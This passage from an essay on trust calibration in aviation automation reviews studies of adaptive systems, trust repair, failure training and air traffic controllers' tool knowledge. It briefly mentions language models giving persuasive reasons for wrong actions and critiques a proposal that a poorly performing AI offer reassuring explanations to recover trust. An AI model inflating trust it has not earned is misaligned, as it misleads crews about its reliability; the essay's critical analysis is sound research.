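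All this assumes that the system's confidence is accurate. The language models in the previous section sometimes gave persuasive reasons for wrong actions, and a high confidence score would make those actions even harder to catch.

### Systems that adapt to the crew

Adaptive systems change what they do according to the user's state. In the loop that Vogl and colleagues describe, sensors record signals such as heart rate, pupil size and gaze, and a model uses them to estimate the pilot's workload or fatigue. The automation takes over a task or hands one back when the estimate gets too high or too low.

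Estimating the pilot's state is the weak point because physiological signals are noisy and vary between people and situations. Vogl and colleagues considered a system based on these signals technically infeasible for now, so their software calculated workload from the tasks on the screen instead. Their experiment therefore assumed that the right time for automation to take over a task was already known, and tested how it should do so.

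In some sessions the automation took over a task without asking, and in others it suggested doing so and left the decision to the aviator. When aviators had the choice, they understood the situation better, trusted the automation more, and spent less time watching a task it was already handling. Vogl and colleagues describe this as better calibrated reliance. But the experiment varied the display and the method of handing over tasks, not the automation's reliability, so it can't show whether aviators relied on the automation only when it was reliable. A system that needs the pilot's consent also can't take over if the pilot is unconscious.

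Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tries to adapt to the user's trust. It works roughly like this:

1. An observer records whether something in the conversation counts for or against the chatbot's trustworthiness, and how strongly. The program combines these judgements into a score between 0 and 1.
2. The program estimates the user's trust on the same scale. About 85 percent of the weight goes to whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers and the rest to the user's own ratings.
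3. It subtracts the chatbot's score from the user's. If the user's trust is 0.80 and the chatbot's trustworthiness is 0.55, the gap is 0.25.
4. If the gap is larger than a set threshold, it classes the user as trusting too much or too little. It then displays a warning and prompts the language model to respond, for example by explaining its limits.

Ding and colleagues ran 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, with 144 recorded steps. The program was supposed to respond to excessive trust with explanations, but corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases observed. Setting different thresholds for different levels of risk did not make the program respond to risk as intended. The program also started from the language model's general benchmark performance, which may differ greatly from its performance on the specific task.

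Six cases without a comparison group are too few to justify recommending corrections, and a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. The program also estimates trust mainly from whether users accept answers, so it can misclassify good judgement as excessive trust. A user who checks five correct answers from an unreliable chatbot before accepting them looks the same as one who accepts them without checking.

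The first step would be the hardest to apply in a cockpit, where no observer can sit behind the crew and grade the system's advice. If the system could reliably grade its own advice, it could withhold bad advice or mark it as doubtful, and would have little need to measure the pilot's trust.

Measuring the pilot's trust in real time is no easier. Ding and colleagues point out that heart rate reflects stress but not necessarily trust. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, suggest that quick decisions and few interventions may indicate high trust. However, a pilot who has no time to intervene behaves the same way. They also note that people may look at something longer because they feel either secure or uncertain. In their experiment with 22 people and two search robots, participants answered trust questionnaires before and after each mission.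 Changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most, but this measure can't be used for a pilot strapped into a seat.

An adaptive system can also pursue the wrong aim. In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose inferring trust from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements, and using it to adjust an AI's explanations. Some of their rules are sensible, such as shortening explanations for people with a heavy workload. But when the AI performs badly, they suggest "corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations to recover trust". A correction or fallback could help, but reassurance would encourage the crew to rely on the system when it is performing badly. The framework is a proposal, so nobody has yet measured the effect of this rule.

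### Repairing trust after an error

Researchers have tried to restore trust after a machine's mistake by having it apologise, explain itself, promise to do better or simply work well again. Webb and Hunt summarise the findings, which are mixed:

| Response | Effect on trust | What the crew learns about the next time |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Stronger soon after the error, then fades | Nothing, unless someone has also fixed the fault |
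| Explanation | Varies, and weaker after a severe error | When the error might happen again, if the explanation is true |
| Promise | Inconsistent | Little, until the system has kept it |
| Successful performance | Rises as successes accumulate | How often the system works |

(The last column is an assessment of what each response could offer a crew, not a finding from those studies.)

No verbal method of restoring trust has proved better than the others. But an apology is the least promising for calibrating trust, because it can raise trust without making the system more reliable or the crew better informed. A good explanation can help the crew judge when to rely on the system, which is more useful than restoring trust in general. For example, a crew that knows a navigation system failed because it lost its satellite signal can keep using it while the signal is good and watch for signal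 loss.

Successful performance is the best evidence, but it accumulates slowly. To be 95 percent sure that a system now fails less than 10 percent of the time, a crew would need to see 29 successes in a row, since a system that failed 10 percent of the time would have such a run only about 5 percent of the time. A crew that uses the system once a week would need more than six months. Simulators and other crews' records can shorten the wait, provided they cover the conditions in which the system failed.

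Trust is hard to restore after some errors. Webb and Hunt deliberately cut communication with the robots during a simulated search. One participant said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead", and added that they had no trust left after the robot broke it. This seems reasonable if the robot might fail the same way again.

Webb and Hunt think researchers have focused too much on repairing trust. They propose "satisficing", which means aiming for enough trust for people and machines to do the present task together. How much is enough depends on the situation. A team might let a slow rover map an empty building by itself, but want a person to control an unreliable drone near civilians. If the team trusts the drone too little to let it fly alone, they can raise that trust or give a person more control, so that the task requires less trust. They can also warn people who trust a robot too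 much.

The second option is the main advantage over repair, because when a crew has good reason to distrust a system, it is better to give the system less to do than to persuade the crew to trust it again. But a crew can trust a system enough to cooperate with it and still trust it more than its reliability justifies. The Patriot crews trusted their system enough to do the job the Army had given them, so a team checking only for too little trust would have found nothing wrong. Preventing this would require warnings about excessive trust, which depend on someone knowing how reliable the system is. Handing control to a person also works only if that person is ready to take it. The framework is still an outline, and it depends on the same uncertain real-time measures of trust as other adaptive systems.

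### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibrating trust is the wrong target for many decisions. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about the distance, but that didn't make the left path a good choice. It might have been better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

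Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust makes sense only if someone can say whether the AI's answer was correct. It also assumes that the user already knows the goals and options, and that the AI doesn't change what the user wants. These assumptions hold in what decision theorists call small-world problems, where people know the possible outcomes, but not in large-world problems, where people may not know all the outcomes or even what they are trying to achieve. For large-world problems, Benk and Sokol want AI tools to help people work out their goals and options, not only choose among existing options.

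They consider the reply that researchers could define good reliance more rigorously with statistical decision theory, but fairly object that this works only when the problem is already settled. Lee and See's idea of specificity supports a stronger reply. The hiker could trust the tool to compare distances without trusting it to judge which path was safe in a storm. Someone who takes its answer about distance as an answer about safety has misjudged what the tool is for, which is a failure of calibration. On this view the goal is sound, but counting how often people accept correct answers is too crude a measure of it.

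This reply covers most of what Benk and Sokol's example shows, but it leaves out what the hiker should do once the tool reaches its limits, which may be the hardest part of the decision.

Many of the decisions crews must make quickly are small-world problems. Two aircraft are on a collision course or they aren't, and the object on a Patriot screen is a missile or a friendly jet. Calibrated trust is a good goal for these, and Benk and Sokol accept it for well-defined problems. A captain with a sick passenger, worsening weather and a fault nobody can explain has a less well-defined problem. By correctly identifying the nearest suitable airport, a planning program might draw the crew's attention away from whether to divert at all.

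A program for that captain could start by asking what matters most on this flight and which options the crew has ruled out. It would be hard to test, because experimenters could not just count right and wrong answers but would have to judge how well the crew had understood the problem. Benk and Sokol acknowledge that people find it hard to call a decision good when it ends in an injury.

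## Training and working practices that change trust, compared

A crew can learn a system's weaknesses from an instructor or a colleague as well as from a display. The simplest way to teach these weaknesses is to warn the crew about them. Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits* (2026) reports that Alex Fiorini, a pilot, told a safety meeting in October that pilots must know when cockpit automation stops helping. But in experiments, many people who have only heard that a system can fail still act as if it won't.

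### Training with failures

In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 participants to supervise a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might be wrong. Those who had seen it fail checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

It is less clear that the training prevented errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that five participants (21 percent) accepted a wrong diagnosis in the test. If each group had 12 people, all five would have to be in the same group for the difference to be clearly more than chance.

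People who had seen wrong diagnoses in training learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses, but the same three researchers had found in a 2006 paper that they didn't check the system any more often while the aid was silent. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested training with missed faults instead. Their 23 participants, all engineering students, looked after a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. All of them were told that the aid could fail. For about half, it also missed two of the ten faults in training. In the test it missed two faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

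| Error in the test | Had met missed faults in training | Had only heard of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The other students learned about as much from a single missed fault during the test as this group had learned from the training. The advantage of training is that people meet their first missed fault where nobody can get hurt. But practice with missed faults did nothing to stop students accepting a wrong diagnosis. In a later experiment with 45 people, tested a week after training, those who had practised with an aid that missed faults were also very prone to accept its wrong diagnoses.

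Crews therefore need to practise responding to each way a system can fail. The GPS failures that the officers of the Royal Majesty knew had usually set off an alarm, so their experience had done little to prepare them for a silent one.

Manzey and colleagues also tested how long the effect lasts. They had 88 engineering students work with a similar aid until it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. Half the students had already met one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. This table shows how many accepted the final one:

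| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Had met an earlier failure | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| 20 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Total | 2 of 44 | 9 of 44 |

The early failure cut wrong acceptances from about 20 percent to 5 percent overall, but almost all of the difference came from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, or about two hours, the two groups did nearly equally well. These numbers are too small to show that the protection wears off, but an airline pilot may go months between failures, and it would be unwise to assume that the effect of one early failure lasts that long.

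The students' trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. Throughout the session they looked at 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent for the others. A crew can apparently regain its trust in a system without losing the habit of checking it.

None of this training eliminated errors, which is consistent with the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Training can still reduce the bias. Warnings can help too, since Chan's short video about complacency helped many more people recognise a compass fault.

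Training with failures could also teach crews too much distrust. If an aid fails in 2 of 10 exercises but in only 1 of 1,000 real cases, a crew that takes the exercises as typical will overestimate the failure rate by a factor of 200. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling crews the real rate, if it is known.

### Checking without seeing

More checking doesn't always help people catch an aid's mistakes. In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 of the 42 students who had an aid accepted its first wrong diagnosis. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard to identify.

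The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual. In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation after the final decision and asked the students what they had seen. Five had accepted the wrong diagnosis after a complete check, and four of them couldn't report the readings correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much too low.

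An instructor who only counts checks would pass these students. It might work better to have trainees say what each reading should be if the diagnosis is right, then read out the actual value, though Manzey and colleagues didn't test this.

### Failures without warning, and taking over by hand

Pilots who know that a simulator session includes a navigation failure can practise dealing with it, but they get little practice in noticing it. To practise noticing failures, they need sessions where a failure comes without warning. Some sessions must also contain no failure, because otherwise a pilot who always distrusts the automation will always be right. Mixing the sessions lets instructors count needless takeovers as well as missed failures.

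After noticing a failure, a crew may have to do the automation's work. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they may need to act in unusual ways. At that moment they ought to be more skilled and less busy than average, but they are often neither. An occasional hand-flown approach in good weather maintains basic handling skills but is poor preparation for taking over from a malfunctioning autopilot in cloud.

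Manzey and colleagues measured how automation affects manual skill among 56 students, who worked by hand before and after a period in which most of them had an aid. One version of the aid only diagnosed faults, another also recommended actions, and a third carried out the actions once the student agreed. Only the students with the third version didn't get better at stabilising the system by hand. Their skill at diagnosis improved as much as everyone else's, probably because they kept checking the aid's diagnoses.

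This evidence is about beginners who missed out on practice, so it doesn't show how fast a captain with thousands of hours loses a skill. But it suggests that crews should practise any part of the job that the automation has taken over completely, since they get no practice at it in normal work.

Manual practice can also change how much pilots rely on automation without changing how much they trust it, because practice can raise their self-confidence. *Understanding Is Key* confirms that self-confidence makes people more likely to work by hand. If practice raises a pilot's confidence more than their skill, the pilot may take over from software that would have done better. Training should therefore show pilots how their results compare with the automation's.

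Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's term "irony", meaning a solution that makes the problem worse, to training and procedures. For example, a company that has trained its pilots to monitor automation may feel safe automating more, which would leave the pilots with less practice at flying.

### Adding AI skills to pilot training

Many airlines use competency-based training, which assesses pilots on observable behaviour such as how they communicate and make decisions. Three related papers from 2026 propose extending it to AI. Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok (2026), in *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry*, match new behaviours to skills that airlines already assess:

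| Existing skill | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Recognising when the AI is uncertain or its behaviour has drifted |
| Decision-making | Evaluating its recommendations critically |
| Communication | Saying clearly when one disagrees with it |
| Workload management | Balancing monitoring against stepping in |

Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human*, want simulator scenarios in which the AI behaves ambiguously and there is no clear right answer. Pilots would practise putting their uncertainty into words and discuss afterwards how they handled it. This training would suit the captain in section 10, who faces a sick passenger, worsening weather and an unexplained fault.

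Such scenarios are a poor way to assess calibrated trust, though. If an examiner gives credit for questioning the AI, a pilot can score well by questioning every recommendation, including the 90 percent that are right. The examiner would also need scenarios with known answers, to count how often the pilot accepts good advice and rejects bad advice.

None of the three papers reports a trial comparing pilots who had this training with pilots who hadn't. Sarikaya and colleagues base their proposal on Turkish Airlines, where two of them work, but the airline's AI systems help with planning flights, rostering crews and predicting maintenance, not with flying. Their evidence is also hard to assess because they cite interviews with staff without saying how many people they interviewed, and their table of data sources doesn't include interviews.

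### Do better prompts improve reliance?

One proposal concerns prompting, the skill of wording a request so that a language model gives a useful answer. For example, a pilot might ask the model to compare two specific responses to moderate turbulence at 35,000 feet instead of just asking what to do. *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era* (Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues, 2026) reports that structured prompts raised average task success from 2.8 to 4.6 in scenarios such as a diversion with little fuel and a loss of communications.

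They take this result from an earlier paper by two of them, and they don't give the number of participants, the scale or how much the scores varied. They call the rise from 2.8 to 4.6 a 64 percent improvement, which makes sense if the scores are counts, such as the number of tasks completed. If the scores are ratings from 1 to 5, the percentage means little because the scale starts at 1. Measured from 1, the scores rose from 1.8 points to 3.6, or 100 percent.

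A bigger problem is that none of the reported results measures appropriate reliance. Structured prompts were associated with higher trust, greater acceptance and better ratings of the AI's support. The higher trust could be justified, since a clearer question may well get a better answer. But a clear question can also get a wrong answer that fits it perfectly, and the pilot may then find that answer more convincing. Only an experiment that included wrong answers could distinguish justified trust from misplaced trust.

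Good design might also make some of this training unnecessary. LeRAAT, the Stanford assistant in section 9, automatically adds flight data, warnings and nearby weather to the pilot's question, so a pilot dealing with a fuel leak doesn't have to remember to type them in.

### How air traffic controllers learn where a tool fails

Crews learn much of what they know about their systems on the job rather than in courses. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied this in British air traffic control. They watched controllers at work in two operations rooms, observed trainees in simulators, and held discussions with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. The study is part of Project Bluebird, which is developing AI agents to manage aircraft, but the controllers discussed the tools they already use.

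One of these tools predicts when aircraft will come too close together. A controller said that at least half of the possible conflicts it showed for a climbing aircraft were not real conflicts, so controllers had to get good at weeding them out. Another said that 90 percent of what the tool did was "spot on", but that some situations made them cautious: "I've been caught out here before." Both estimates can be true, because the tool could be right about most traffic and still give many false alarms for climbing aircraft.

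Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge "trust contours". Like contour lines on a map, they mark the situations where a tool deserves more or less trust. In Lee and See's terms, the controllers' trust has high resolution and specificity. The controllers also have workarounds for situations where the tool is weak.

Knowledge of the contours spreads through conversation. Controllers watch one another, notice a shortcut or an unusual choice of altitude, and ask about it, so a newcomer can learn in weeks what took colleagues years to find out. Controllers work in fixed groups called watches, and each watch uses the same equipment somewhat differently.

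Stories can spread mistakes as easily as good advice. False rumours about Auto GCAS, for example, spread among F-16 pilots. Differences between watches may be harmless preferences, or one watch may be ignoring a warning that another has good reason to heed. Procter and Rouncefield observe that air traffic control is safe even though its tools are imperfect, but they didn't test the controllers' judgements against what the aircraft then did. When a controller wrongly dismisses a warning, there is often no accident because a colleague or a pilot notices the danger. The controller may then pass on the habit as a tip.

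Learning case by case also requires many cases. Controllers use their tools on every shift, but pilots rarely get a TCAS order. The European radar data in section 2 work out at about one order per 7,700 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every ten years. No one can learn how TCAS behaves at that rate, so pilots have to depend on rules, simulators and other people's experience.

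Frequent updates to an AI agent would cause a similar difficulty, as with the uncrewed aircraft in section 8, so controllers would need to hear about changes in its behaviour as soon as the new software arrived.

### Rules, discretion and reports

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. Training addresses the users, but organisations can also change what crews do or know through their rules and how they handle mistakes.

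| Practice | What it changes | Where it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule to use or obey the system | Behaviour | The crew has only seconds and the system is better informed | The crew obeys when the system is wrong |
| Discretion | Who decides | The crew has time and independent information | The crew gives up a protection without knowing it |
| Incident feedback | Beliefs about the system | There are many cases with known outcomes | A few memorable cases count for too much |
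| No-blame reporting | What the organisation knows | Crews see faults that managers don't | Reports don't show how often the system fails |

(The table is an assessment based on the cases in the earlier sections, not the result of an experiment.)

A rule can improve safety without changing anyone's trust. Ordering the crew in section 1 to accept everything would cut its errors from 30 to 10, even if its trust in the system stayed just as low. But the rule reduces overall harm only if misuse is less than five times as harmful as disuse. Like the rule to obey TCAS, it also needs exceptions for cases where the crew can see that obeying would be dangerous.

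Crews also need practice in carrying the rule out, or they may obey too late.

Another kind of rule leaves the decision to the crew but requires them to look at independent evidence first. If the Royal Majesty's officers had been required to write down the Loran position beside each hourly GPS position, the error would have been visible in their records by the first evening, even if they trusted GPS completely. Following such a rule takes a few minutes, and it is useful even when nobody knows how reliable the system is.

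Discretion is better when the crew has information that the system and the people who write the rules lack. The Norwegian ferry captains who gave way to cruise ships knew what those ships' crews expected. But discretion works well only if crews understand the choice, and the Navy had not taught the McCain's crew what they gave up in backup mode.

Not all feedback helps crews use their discretion well. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants learned immediately how well they had done with the automation's help. Their results rose and fell with its reliability, but their trust depended on how reliable it was at the start, and then fell in both groups. This may be because a score for joint work doesn't show whether the person or the automation made the mistake. An airline that sends a crew the recording of its last TCAS encounter should therefore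 show what the order was, what the crew did and how far apart the aircraft would have passed otherwise.

Organisations can give such feedback only if they find out what happened. Sarikaya and colleagues say that Turkish Airlines encourages staff to report odd behaviour by AI systems under a "Just Culture" policy. Such policies aim to let people admit honest mistakes without punishment, but still hold them responsible for recklessness. A policy like this might have helped on the Royal Majesty, where the second officer reported seeing a buoy he hadn't seen, although a young officer may hide a lapse from his captain whatever the policy.

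Crews' own reports are useful for learning why they act as they do, but not for measuring how often. The survey of pilots in section 2 found reasons for ignoring TCAS that radar data could not show, but radar data showed far more incorrect responses than the pilots reported. An airline needs both kinds of information before it decides whether to retrain its pilots, rewrite the rule or fix the system.

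Protection from blame is also incomplete if nobody has said who answers for a decision made with an AI's help. According to Sarikaya and colleagues, this uncertainty can discourage staff from challenging the AI, especially in hierarchical workplaces. An employee who expects trouble for overruling advice that turns out to be right, but none for following advice that turns out to be wrong, may follow the AI because it is safer, even without trusting it.
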